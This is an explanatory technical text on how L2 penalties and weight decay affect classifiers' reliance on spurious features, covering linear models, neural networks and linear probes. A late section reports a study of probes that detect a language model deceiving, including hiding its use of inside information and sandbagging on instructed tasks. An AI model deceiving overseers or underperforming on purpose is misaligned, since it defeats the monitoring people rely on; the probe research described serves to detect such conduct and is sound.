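The two theories differ in their assumptions about the core feature. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature is free of noise, so a classifier trained with squared loss would use only that feature. In Lim and colleagues' data, the inputs vary around their cluster centres, and no linear classifier can give every example the same margin.

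Noise in the core feature also affects linear discriminant analysis, which models how the features are distributed in each class and gives more weight to those that vary little within a class. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared it with unpenalized logistic regression in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Their data resembled Puli and colleagues', with 1,026 features, but the core feature varied around the label with a standard deviation of 0.15. Logistic regression relied substantially on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples, whereas discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

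With unlimited data, the formula for discriminant analysis gives a relative reliance on the shortcut of 0.05 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, regardless of the shortcut's scale. Removing the advantage of scale therefore helps most when the core feature is reliable. Bag-of-words features capture sentiment imperfectly, so neither margin control nor discriminant analysis is likely to remove all the weight from a word like "free".

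## When a stronger penalty does reduce reliance, and how far

Noise in the core feature also affects whether a stronger L2 penalty helps. In the earlier example with a noisy core feature, the penalty slightly lowered relative reliance on the spurious feature, but the reduction can be much larger.

### A formula for independent features

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature is

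xⱼ = mⱼy + noise

where the noise has an average of zero and a variance of sⱼ, and is independent of the noise in the other features. The mean shift mⱼ is half the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes. For ridge regression with unlimited data, setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

(sⱼ + λ)wⱼ = mⱼ(1 − Σₖ mₖwₖ)

The expression in brackets is the same for every feature, so each weight is proportional to

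mⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) note in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that the penalty is equivalent to adding random noise to every feature during training. This is why the penalty adds λ to the noise variance.

If the spurious feature has mean shift m₁ and noise variance s₁, and the core feature has m₂ and s₂, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is

(m₁/m₂) × (s₂ + λ)/(s₁ + λ)

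The second factor moves towards 1 as λ grows. If the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature, this factor starts above 1, so a stronger penalty lowers relative reliance. If the spurious feature is noisier, the factor starts below 1 and a stronger penalty raises relative reliance.

### A less noisy spurious feature

Suppose both features have a mean shift of 1, and the noise variance is 0.25 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. The table gives the weights and the accuracy in per cent for normally distributed noise. In the last column, the spurious feature's relation to the label is reversed at test time.

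| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Relative reliance | Accuracy, ordinary data | Accuracy, spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 4 | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.191 | 0.599 | 3.1 | 98.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.348 | 1.6 | 97.9 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 1.07 | 96.6 | 47.4 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 96.3 | 50 |

The penalty does help here. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers relative reliance from 4 to 1.6 and raises accuracy on the reversed data by 23 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary data falls by less than 1 point. The core weight even grows at first, because the shrinking spurious weight leaves more of the label for the core feature to explain.

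However, accuracy on the reversed data never exceeds 50 per cent, whereas a classifier that used only the core feature would be 84 per cent accurate on both kinds of data. Choosing λ by ordinary accuracy would also lead to no penalty.

If the two noise variances are swapped, raising λ from 0 to 1 increases relative reliance from 0.25 to 0.63 and lowers accuracy on the reversed data from 91 to 68 per cent.

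### Why reliance has a floor

As λ grows, the ratio of the weights approaches m₁/m₂, the ratio of the mean shifts, as in the class-mean-difference limit. If the spurious feature is the less noisy one, the ratio falls towards m₁/m₂ but never below it. A penalty can therefore cancel the advantage the spurious feature gets from being less noisy, but not the advantage it gets from its association with the label.

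How much the penalty can help therefore depends on the mean shifts. If the spurious feature's mean shift were 0.8 instead of 1, accuracy on the reversed data would rise from 20 per cent without a penalty to 49 per cent at λ = 1, and would approach 63 per cent as λ increases further. With a mean shift of 1.2, it would approach only 35 per cent. A spurious feature that is highly correlated with the label tends to have a large mean shift, so much of the classifier's reliance on it tends to remain even under a very strong penalty.

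### Rare words and accidental associations

The formula also applies to word indicators if the words are independent within each class and the classifier has an intercept. If a word occurs in a share f⁺ of positive documents and f⁻ of negative ones, its mean shift is (f⁺ − f⁻)/2 and its noise variance is the average of f⁺(1 − f⁺) and f⁻(1 − f⁻). A rare word has a low noise variance because it is absent from nearly every document.

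In the earlier two-word example, the common spurious word has a noise variance of 0.084, compared with 0.005 for the rare core word. Because the spurious word is noisier, the penalty raises relative reliance from 0.95 at λ = 0 to 2.6 at λ = 0.01. If the rare word were spurious and the common word core, relative reliance would fall from 1.06 to 0.39 over the same range and approach 0.06 as λ increased further.

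This is why the penalty works well against many accidental associations. A neutral word might occur in only five training reviews, all of them positive by chance. If logistic regression fits each word alone, as in the earlier example, this word gets a weight of 1.18 at C = 1, 0.22 at C = 0.1 and 0.025 at C = 0.01. It has lost 98 per cent of its weight, compared with 43 per cent for the common spurious word. Five documents can contribute very little to the loss, so even a weak penalty outweighs them, whereas shrinking a common word's weight worsens the predictions for hundreds of documents.

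The disadvantage is that the weights on rare core words shrink too. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in 4 per cent of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They scaled the features so that differences in average size could not explain the result. On test examples with any useful features active, logistic regression with the best L2 penalty reached 66 per cent accuracy, while dropout, which randomly removes features during training, reached 73 per cent. Dropout acts roughly like a penalty that applies to a feature's weight only on examples where the feature is active, so rare features can keep large weights.

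### A few training images with a spurious pattern

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied rare spurious features in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They added a pattern, such as a small square in one corner or a fixed patch of random noise, to some training images from a single class. They used three standard datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion (clothing) and CIFAR10 (photographs of objects). They altered between 0 and 5,000 images in MNIST and Fashion, and between 0 and 1,000 in CIFAR10.

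They measured reliance with a spurious score, the share of test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the score increased significantly once three training images contained it, on all three datasets and for both target classes they tried. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed. On MNIST, for example, it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 per cent across all the networks. Accuracy on images from other classes with the pattern added began to fall further when about 10 to 100 training images contained the pattern.

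Natural backgrounds had a similar effect. In nine trials with photographs, a background such as autumn scenery appeared in training with only one class of object. Ten such training images were enough to change the predictions significantly in five of the trials.

Yang and colleagues then trained networks with different strengths of weight decay, using between 1 and 100 altered images. At a suitable strength, weight decay lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on images with the pattern, without much loss of ordinary accuracy. Adding random noise to the inputs also helped, but gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, helped only when it also lowered ordinary accuracy. None of the methods removed the reliance completely. Because Yang and colleagues averaged the results over the numbers of altered images, the experiment does not show whether weight decay becomes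 less useful as a pattern becomes more common.

### When the penalty helps in the linear model

Yang and colleagues also analysed linear regression with squared loss, in a model where a share γ of the positive training examples contain the pattern and no negative ones do. They identify two situations in which an L2 penalty improves accuracy and lowers the prediction difference, which is how much the output rises when the pattern is added:

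- The core feature has little noise, the pattern is rare, and the pattern is large compared with the noise in the part of the input where it appears.
- The core feature is very noisy, and both the frequency of the pattern and its size relative to the noise are moderate.

The prediction difference alone is weak evidence, because it falls whenever all the outputs shrink, like the covariance K that Bombari and Mondelli used. But their solution for the weights also gives relative reliance. It has the form m/(s + λ), where the pattern has a mean shift of γL/2 and a noise variance of

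σ² + (γ/2)(1 − γ)L²

L is the length of the pattern and σ² is the variance of the background noise. The second term arises because some positive examples have the pattern and others do not. In this model, λ affects accuracy on negative examples with the pattern added only by changing relative reliance. The penalty therefore improves that accuracy exactly when the pattern's noise variance is smaller than the core feature's.

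One of their illustrations uses L² = 5, σ² = 0.1 and a core noise variance of 0.5. The table gives the relative reliance for these values, assuming the core feature is as large as the pattern.

| Positive examples with the pattern | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 10 per cent | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| 20 per cent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 per cent | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

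The penalty removes two thirds of the reliance on the rarest pattern, has no effect on reliance when the pattern's frequency is 20 per cent, and increases reliance on the most common pattern. The floor on reliance also rises in proportion to the pattern's frequency.

### Rare patterns that survive regularization

Even very rare patterns can affect a neural network's predictions. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) added a small letter to a single training image and compared its effect on the trained network with that of random patches. In the strongest of 100 cases on MNIST, the letter raised the average predicted probability of the image's class to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for random patches. Dropout, data augmentation and batch normalization did not reliably prevent this, but the experiments did not include weight decay.

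*The Secret Sharer* (2018) tested weight decay on a small language model that had overfitted its training text. The researchers could still extract rare sequences they had inserted into the text. This is consistent with the results on images, because weight decay can weaken a pattern's influence without removing it. A sequence may be extractable even if the model gives it only a somewhat higher probability than the alternatives.

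### Hidden common causes

Janzing also used simulated data with 30 inputs and 1,000 examples to test the argument that ridge regression can reduce errors from hidden common causes. In Janzing's model, these errors tend to lie along directions in which the inputs vary little, and a ridge penalty shrinks those directions most. Janzing estimated the strength of the hidden causes from this tendency and used the estimate to set λ.

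A run counted as a success if the weights were clearly closer to the true causal effects than both the least-squares weights and weights of zero. Ridge regression succeeded in 69 per cent of runs with this λ, but in only 8 per cent with λ chosen by cross-validation. On real data, Janzing predicted the taste of red wine from its ingredients but left out alcohol, which is correlated with several of the others. He treated the weights from the full list of ingredients as the true effects. Relative to these, the error of the weights was 0.45 with the estimated λ and close to 0.8 with cross-validation.

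These improvements would not necessarily make a classifier more accurate, because the error measure also counts weights that have the right proportions but are too large. The analysis by Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues includes an extreme case, in which the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. They define a confounding strength ζ, which is the share of the squared length of the least-squares weights that comes from hidden causes. With unlimited data and ζ between 0 and 1, the best penalty for predicting the effects of interventions is

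λ = ζ/(1 − ζ)

For ζ = 0.5, this gives λ = 1, which halves every weight. If the causal and hidden parts of the weights are equally long and at right angles, the squared error in the weights also halves. But relative reliance doesn't change, and neither does any classification based on the sign of the output.

### Conditions under which the penalty helps

A stronger L2 penalty can reduce relative reliance on a spurious feature in the following cases:

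- **Less noise than the core feature:** the features are roughly independent within each class, and the spurious one varies less there. For accuracy to exceed 50 per cent when the spurious feature reverses, its mean shift must also be smaller than the core feature's.
- **Few training examples:** the association is rare or accidental, and the core features are common enough to keep most of their weight.
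- **Hidden causes in low-variance directions:** the errors they cause lie mainly where the inputs vary little, and the developer can choose λ by something other than in-distribution accuracy.

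## Weight decay in neural networks and the penalty in linear probes

In the linear classifiers discussed so far, the features were fixed and the penalty applied only to the weights that combine them. A neural network learns its own features, and weight decay usually shrinks the weights of every layer. The last layer is still a linear classifier on the activations of the layer before it, but the earlier layers can make those activations larger or smaller, so results for linear classifiers may not carry over.

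One difference is that an L2 penalty on both layers of a two-layer network acts like an L1 penalty on a feature's overall weight. Suppose a feature passes through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second, so that its overall weight is w = ab. The L2 penalty on the two weights is (λ/2)(a² + b²). For a given w, this is smallest when a and b are equal in magnitude, where it equals λ|w|. The L1 effect does not protect against spurious features, because a strong L1 penalty removes the rare core word in the two-word example before the common spurious one.

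### Strong penalties and the rarest group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested much stronger L2 penalties than usual on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using two datasets with a known spurious feature. Waterbirds combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

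Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Sagawa and colleagues compared two training objectives. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one:

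max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ loss of image i, summed over the n_g images in group g

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. The default L2 penalty coefficient for ResNet50 is 0.0001, and Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and objective | Training, default penalty | Training, strong penalty | Test, default penalty | Test, strong penalty |
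|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 100.0 | 35.7 | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 100.0 | 97.5 | 76.9 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 99.9 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 37.8 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 100.0 | 93.4 | 41.1 | 86.7 |

The strong penalty raised worst-group test accuracy only when combined with group DRO. With ordinary training, it lowered that accuracy on both datasets, by almost 39 percentage points on Waterbirds.

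With the default penalty, the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the rarest group, and made almost all their errors on new images. Group DRO minimizes the training loss on the worst group, so it had little left to improve because that loss was already close to zero.

With the strong penalty, the network cannot fit every training image. Under ordinary training, the errors are concentrated in the rarest group because it contributes so little to the average loss. In the Waterbirds training set, this group is the 56 waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2 per cent of the images. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The strong penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of the good training accuracy under group DRO carries over to new images.

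When the L2 penalty is very strong, a linear classifier's weight on each feature is proportional to that feature's covariance with the label. Group DRO in effect makes images from groups with a high loss count more in training. If all four groups counted equally, the background would have no covariance with the type of bird, so a strongly penalized classifier would give it no weight. Ordinary training keeps the proportions of the training set, in which this covariance is large.

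A developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed the problem. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised average test accuracy under ordinary training from 94.8 to 95.8 per cent while worst-group accuracy fell.

Early stopping gave the same pattern on the images. Worst-group test accuracy fell to 6.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 25.0 per cent on CelebA with ordinary training, but reached 86.0 and 88.3 per cent with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, a task in which words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. With group DRO, early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent, but a stronger L2 penalty gave results similar to or worse than those with no penalty. The penalty therefore does not always help, even with group DRO.

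In one experiment, however, weight decay seems to have reduced reliance on spurious features. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares training methods that receive masks marking the parts of an input a network should ignore. On the DecoyDERM dataset, the worst-group accuracy of four such methods depended on the strength of weight decay but hardly at all on the share of training examples that had masks. All of these methods also penalize use of the masked parts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. Another method, which applied that penalty more strongly, gave about the same accuracy at every strength of weight decay.

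### A shortcut on few inputs or many

The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimizer. Treny Ortega's *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* tests two common ways of shrinking weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with an L2 penalty adds λ times each weight to that weight's gradient. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size and shrinks the weight in a separate step.

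Treny Ortega trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. The network received the 196 pixels of each image and 196 extra inputs carrying a shortcut, whose sign matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images. In one version the shortcut occupied 4 of the extra inputs, and in the other it was spread evenly over all 196, with the same sum of squared values in both.

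The same λ has different effects in SGD and AdamW, so Treny Ortega compared networks that all had a training loss of 0.10. The table gives their percentage accuracy, averaged over ten runs, on test images where the shortcut always had the wrong sign.

| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 46.4 | 50.6 |
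| AdamW | 76.8 | 24.0 |
| SGD, weights kept in a ball | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| SGD, weights kept in a box | 76.4 | 20.8 |

With the shortcut removed, accuracy was at least 93.6 per cent for all five methods, so every network had learned to recognize the digits. The errors in the table therefore come from the shortcut, which outweighed the digit in many images.

As in the linear examples, reliance on the shortcut grew as the L2 penalty became stronger, and accuracy on reversed shortcuts fell well below 50 per cent. AdamW's weight decay also increased reliance. Without decay, accuracy on reversed shortcuts was about 96 per cent for both the concentrated and the spread-out shortcut. With a decay of 20, it fell to 75.0 per cent for the concentrated shortcut and 31.9 per cent for the spread-out one.

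### The ball and the box

The last two rows of the table explain most of the difference between SGD and AdamW. An L2 penalty acts much like keeping the weights inside a ball, where the sum of their squares cannot exceed R². AdamW roughly keeps them inside a box, where no weight can exceed B in absolute value. Each of its gradient steps changes a weight by at most about η, the step size, while the decay shrinks the weight by ηλ|w|. A weight therefore stops growing once λ|w| reaches about 1. Treny Ortega cites a proof by Xie and Li that, under idealized conditions, AdamW ends up in a box with B = 1/λ if it converges.

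Suppose the shortcut is spread over k inputs, each with a value of 1/√k. In a box, a hidden unit responds to it most strongly by setting all k weights to B, which gives a response of

k × B/√k = B√k

In a box, the strongest possible response to the shortcut is 2B when it covers 4 inputs and 14B, seven times as large, when it covers 196. In a ball, the strongest possible response is R in both cases, because the norm required depends on the shortcut's length and not on how many inputs carry it. A ball also limits the weights on the shortcut and the digit jointly, whereas a box limits each weight separately, so relying on the shortcut in a box doesn't restrict the weights on the digit.

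To check this explanation, Treny Ortega trained networks with plain SGD and moved the weights back into a ball or a box after every step. The ball reproduced the results of SGD with L2, and the box came close to those of AdamW.

An exact calculation for a linear model gives the same ordering. The core feature equals the label on average, with a noise variance of 0.1, and the shortcut agrees with 90 per cent of labels. Unconstrained least squares gives a weight of 0.78 to the core feature and 0.17 to the shortcut, so relative reliance on the shortcut, the ratio of the second weight to the first, is 0.22. Treny Ortega calculates that limiting the L2 norm of the weights to 0.56 changes them to 0.49 and 0.27, which raises relative reliance to 0.56 and lowers accuracy on reversed shortcuts from 99.3 to 91.9 per cent. The earlier formula for independent features predicts this increase because the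 shortcut's noise variance, 0.36, is higher than the core feature's. Under box constraints, which limit each weight separately, that give the same training loss, accuracy is 94.3 per cent if the shortcut occupies one input and the core feature four, but 50 per cent if both occupy four.

By this reasoning, AdamW's weight decay should limit reliance on a single word such as "free" more than on a whole group of words naming a film genre. These experiments did not include text, so this prediction is untested here, and the effect has limits even on digits. When the shortcut was twice as large, AdamW no longer did worse than SGD on the spread-out version. When the shortcut agreed with only 80 or 90 per cent of labels, the two methods differed by at most 9 points at the same training loss.

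The box is also only part of the explanation. When Treny Ortega mixed the digit and shortcut inputs through random rotations, the box and the ball gave almost the same accuracy, but AdamW still did about 6 to 8 points better than SGD with L2. Shortcuts in real images overlap with the object in a similar way. In a deep network, the box also limits the weights of every layer, so the number of pixels a shortcut covers may matter less than how the later layers represent it.

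### Do shortcuts need larger weights?

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong Xuan Khanh and Truong Quynh Hoa propose that weight decay eventually makes networks abandon shortcuts. They assume that a network can fit its training data either with a shortcut or with real features, and that the shortcut solution has the larger norm. Training finds the shortcut first. Once the loss is near zero, its gradient almost vanishes and weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant proportion at each step. The number of steps before the norm reaches that of the other solution is then proportional to

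(1/(ηλ)) × log(V_sc/V_st)

where η is the step size, and V_sc and V_st are the squared norms of the shortcut solution and the solution with real features. Very weak decay would take too long, and very strong decay would stop the network from learning at all, so an intermediate strength should work best.

The proof tracks the norm of the weights, but a smaller norm does not imply different features. In a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, halving every weight changes no prediction, just as in a linear classifier. The paper's comparison of network designs includes two versions of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. The squared norm fell by about two thirds from its peak in both, but the version with batch normalization reached 78.1 per cent accuracy on images without the shortcut, while the version with group normalization reached only 50.5 per cent.

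Khanh and Hoa are also inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. Under their definition, the shortcut has the larger norm, but it has the smaller norm in their argument for why training finds it first and in their discussion of language models. This matters because weight decay would favour the shortcut if its norm were smaller.

They argue that the norm is larger because a shortcut concentrates its information in a few directions and therefore needs large weights there. In linear classifiers, however, the norm needed to use a feature depends on the feature's scale. The shortcut in their main experiment is a coloured border 4 pixels wide. It covers 448 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so a network could use it with many small weights. They also cite norm ratios of up to 37 as evidence, but the ratio of 37 for which they give both norms compares networks trained on CelebA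 with weak and strong decay, which would differ in norm whatever features they used.

In the main experiment, the border colour matched the class in 95 per cent of training images. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images without borders. For the small network, weak decay means coefficients of 0.001 to 0.01, intermediate decay 0.05 to 0.3, and strong decay 0.5 to 1.0.

| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
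|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 58–69 | 55–58 | 26–44 |
| ResNet18 without normalization | 60.0 | 69.8 | 49.5 |
| ResNet18 with batch normalization | 73.9 | 78.1 | 74.7 |

The small network did best under weak decay, although a caption in the paper places its peak in the intermediate range. ResNet18 did best under intermediate decay both with and without batch normalization, as the theory predicts, but each result comes from a single run. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across four runs of the small network. If ResNet18 varies as much, its gain of 9.8 points without batch normalization is probably real, but its gain of 4.2 points with batch normalization could be chance. Accuracy on images without borders also depends on how well the network learned the task overall, so the low accuracy under strong decay does not necessarily mean that the network relied more on the border.

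How often the border matched the class affected accuracy more than most changes in weight decay did. With intermediate decay, the small network was 78.2 per cent accurate when the border matched the class in half of the training images, 58.5 per cent when it matched in 95 per cent, and 10.2 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes, when it always matched.

On other data, intermediate decay did not help. A small network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy between 7.2 and 9.3 per cent at every decay strength from 0.0001 to 1.0. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as decay increased, from 89.1 to 88.0 and then 87.0 per cent. Khanh and Hoa attribute these failures to the lack of a clean separation in norm between the two kinds of solution. They cannot yet predict that separation from the task,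 so a developer could not tell in advance whether weight decay would help.

### Default penalties in linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier whose inputs are the activations inside a trained network. Researchers use probes to detect, for example, whether a statement that a language model has processed is false or deceptive. Training a probe doesn't change the network, so this is the simpler case of fixed features. The analysis of linear text classifiers applies directly, with activations in place of words.

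Probes with ordinary penalties often do much worse on data from a new source. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict writers' proficiency in a foreign language from their essays. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages, and seven embedding models turned them into vectors. Agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 on new essays from the same collections but 0.379 on a collection left out of training. A baseline that used only text, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes lost most of their advantage over it.

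Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the probes learned associations between proficiency and the topic or language of each collection. Their linear probes used scikit-learn's default penalties, which did not prevent the drop in accuracy, but the experiment does not show whether other penalty strengths would have done better. Small neural networks used as probes lost accuracy too.

### A medical probe and the class-mean difference

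Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, attribute one failure of a probe to the L2 penalty. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and colloquial internet English. They trained probes to recognize correct answers from the activations of four language models. The training set was 800 texts in textbook style, one for each answer to 400 of the questions.

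They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing at random gives 0.5. On held-out questions, a logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty and C = 1 averaged an AUROC of 0.775 in textbook style and 0.631 in clinical notes, the most distant style because of their abbreviations and sentence fragments.

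A second probe scored each text along the difference between the class means for correct and wrong answers. On clinical notes, its AUROC was 0.070 higher than the logistic probe's. Mishra and colleagues describe this second probe as unregularized and conclude that the L2 penalty made the logistic probe depend too much on textbook style.

When the classes are the same size, as they are here, the weights of a logistic regression approach the direction of the class-mean difference as the L2 penalty grows. AUROC depends only on the direction of the weights, so comparing the class-mean difference with logistic regression at C = 1 amounts to comparing an extremely strong penalty with a moderate one. The extremely strong penalty did better on clinical notes, which suggests that, if anything, the penalty at C = 1 was too weak.

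Other results fit this reading. With 800 training texts, C = 1 corresponds to a λ of only 0.00125, and each text has between 2,304 and 4,096 activations. A probe with so many inputs can probably fit almost any labels, including by using chance patterns in the training texts. The logistic probe also gave many probabilities close to 0 or 1, and in one case it misclassified both answers to the same question with near certainty. A stronger penalty would have kept the probabilities closer to one half.

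If the cause is too weak a penalty, the class-mean difference should do worse in textbook style, where patterns specific to that style are useful, and better in the other three styles. The evidence is mixed. The table gives the average AUROC over the four language models. Its figures for the other three styles include rewritten versions of the training questions, which the figures above do not.

| Style | Logistic regression, C = 1 | Class-mean difference |
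|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |

The class-mean difference did better only on clinical notes. The averages over all four styles were almost identical, at 0.721 and 0.724. The expected pattern was clearer when Mishra and colleagues read the activations at the first word of the answer instead of the end of the question. The class-mean difference then lost 0.072 in textbook style but gained 0.054 in colloquial style and 0.118 on clinical notes.

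Mishra and colleagues do not report results for values of C other than 1, which would directly test whether the penalty is harmful or too weak. If it is harmful, AUROC on clinical notes should rise as C increases above 1. If it is too weak, AUROC should rise as C falls below 1, towards the value for the class-mean difference.

Even a clear gain would not prove that a stronger penalty reduces reliance on spurious features. The language model that rewrote the answers tended to make correct ones longer, and a classifier that used only word count reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten texts. Length is therefore a spurious feature, but it remains associated with the label when the style changes. A strong penalty could do well on clinical notes partly by relying more on length. The probes also detect something other than length, because they still reached an AUROC of 0.653 when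 Mishra and colleagues trained and tested them on the original answers, whose length is almost unrelated to correctness.

### Which directions carry over

As in ridge regression, an L2 penalty shrinks a probe's fit most along the principal components with the least variance. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide evidence on whether those are the right components to shrink. They trained logistic regression probes to detect deception in responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The 231 training responses came from role-playing scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie.

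The probes were then tested on detecting deception in three other settings. In the first, the model acted as a trader and reported on its use of inside information. In the second, it answered a question about that use after hiding it. In the third, called sandbagging, the model was instructed to perform badly on some tasks. AUROC was 0.706 for the trader's reports, 0.874 for its answers and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on data from each setting, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect deception better than the original probes did.

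Yoo and Skapars next searched for a smaller set of components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC in the new setting, while still fitting the probe's weights on the role-playing data alone. They selected between 8 and 15 components on average. On held-out responses, these probes nearly matched those trained on the new settings, with an AUROC of 0.929 for the trader's reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. These figures are an upper bound on what a developer could achieve without labels from the new setting, because the search used those labels to choose components.

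In searches on the full data for each setting, only 5 of the 35 chosen components were among the 20 with the most variance, slightly fewer than a random choice from 100 would give on average. By contrast, 11 of the 15 components that the original probe relied on most were in the top 20. Probes that used as many components as the search chose, but took those with the most variance, did as well as the search only on the trader's answers to the question and much worse in the other two settings.

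A stronger L2 penalty would therefore probably not shift the probe toward the components that carry over, because it would shrink many of them more than the ones the original probe already relies on. A weaker penalty would shrink them less, but the probe would also fit more noise because there are only 231 training responses. Yoo and Skapars used a penalty strength of λ = 10 throughout, so they tested neither change. Their results also come from one language model and one source of training data.

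They also tried to choose components without using labels from the new settings. They showed a second language model the training responses with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how likely it was to indicate deception elsewhere. The model gave low ratings to contrasts that depended on particular wording, such as an explicit "No". Probes using the 19 highest-rated components reached an AUROC of 0.881 for the trader's reports, closing 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the search. For sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25 per cent of the gap.

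## Penalties and training data that say which features are spurious

The ordinary L2 penalty applies with the same strength to the weights of "free" and "boring". People can tell which word is spurious, and developers can use that judgement in training. They can penalize the weights of spurious words more heavily, or add training texts in which those words occur with the opposite label. Both approaches have raised accuracy on edited reviews by far more than any choice of C did.

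### Separate penalties for core and spurious words

Wang and colleagues divided the vocabulary into core words C, spurious words S and remaining words R, and trained logistic regression to minimize

total loss + (λ_c/|C|) Σ w² over C + (λ_s/|S|) Σ w² over S + (λ_r/|R|) Σ w² over R

where |C|, |S| and |R| are the numbers of words in the groups. Setting λ_c to zero lets core words take large weights at no cost.

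Two students labelled the words after a round of training to settle disagreements. They first labelled only the words with large weights in an ordinary classifier. They then searched the whole vocabulary for more core words, which raised the total from 65 to 362 for IMDB and from 76 to 293 for Kindle.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The short core list contains only words with large weights, and the full list covers the whole vocabulary.

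| Method | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, edited | Kindle, ordinary | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L2 penalty | 84.5 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
| Spurious words removed | 83.5 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 51.0 |
| Penalty on listed spurious words only | 83.8 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 |
| Penalty on all words outside the short core list | 82.1 | 65.8 | 84.3 | 55.7 |
| Penalty on all words outside the full core list | 84.3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 64.1 |

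With the full core list, accuracy on edited reviews rose by 13.3 points on IMDB and 22.9 points on Kindle, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The Kindle baseline is unusually low, since the classifier with the best C in the earlier sweep reached 53.4 per cent with slightly different training data. Compared with that sweep's best results, the gains are 8.3 points on IMDB and 10.7 on Kindle, which sampling noise would not easily explain.

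The weights changed as intended. In Wang and colleagues' example, the weight of "Spielberg" fell from 0.712 to 0.290 and that of "interesting" rose from 0.576 to 0.874, so relative reliance fell from 1.24 to 0.33. In the IMDB classifier trained with a penalty on all non-core words, the 30 words with the largest weights were all core words.

Penalizing only the listed spurious words helped much less. For IMDB, this left about 1,860 words unpenalized because the annotators had put them in neither group, and the classifier could shift weight to those. Removing the listed words, which is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty on them, has the same weakness.

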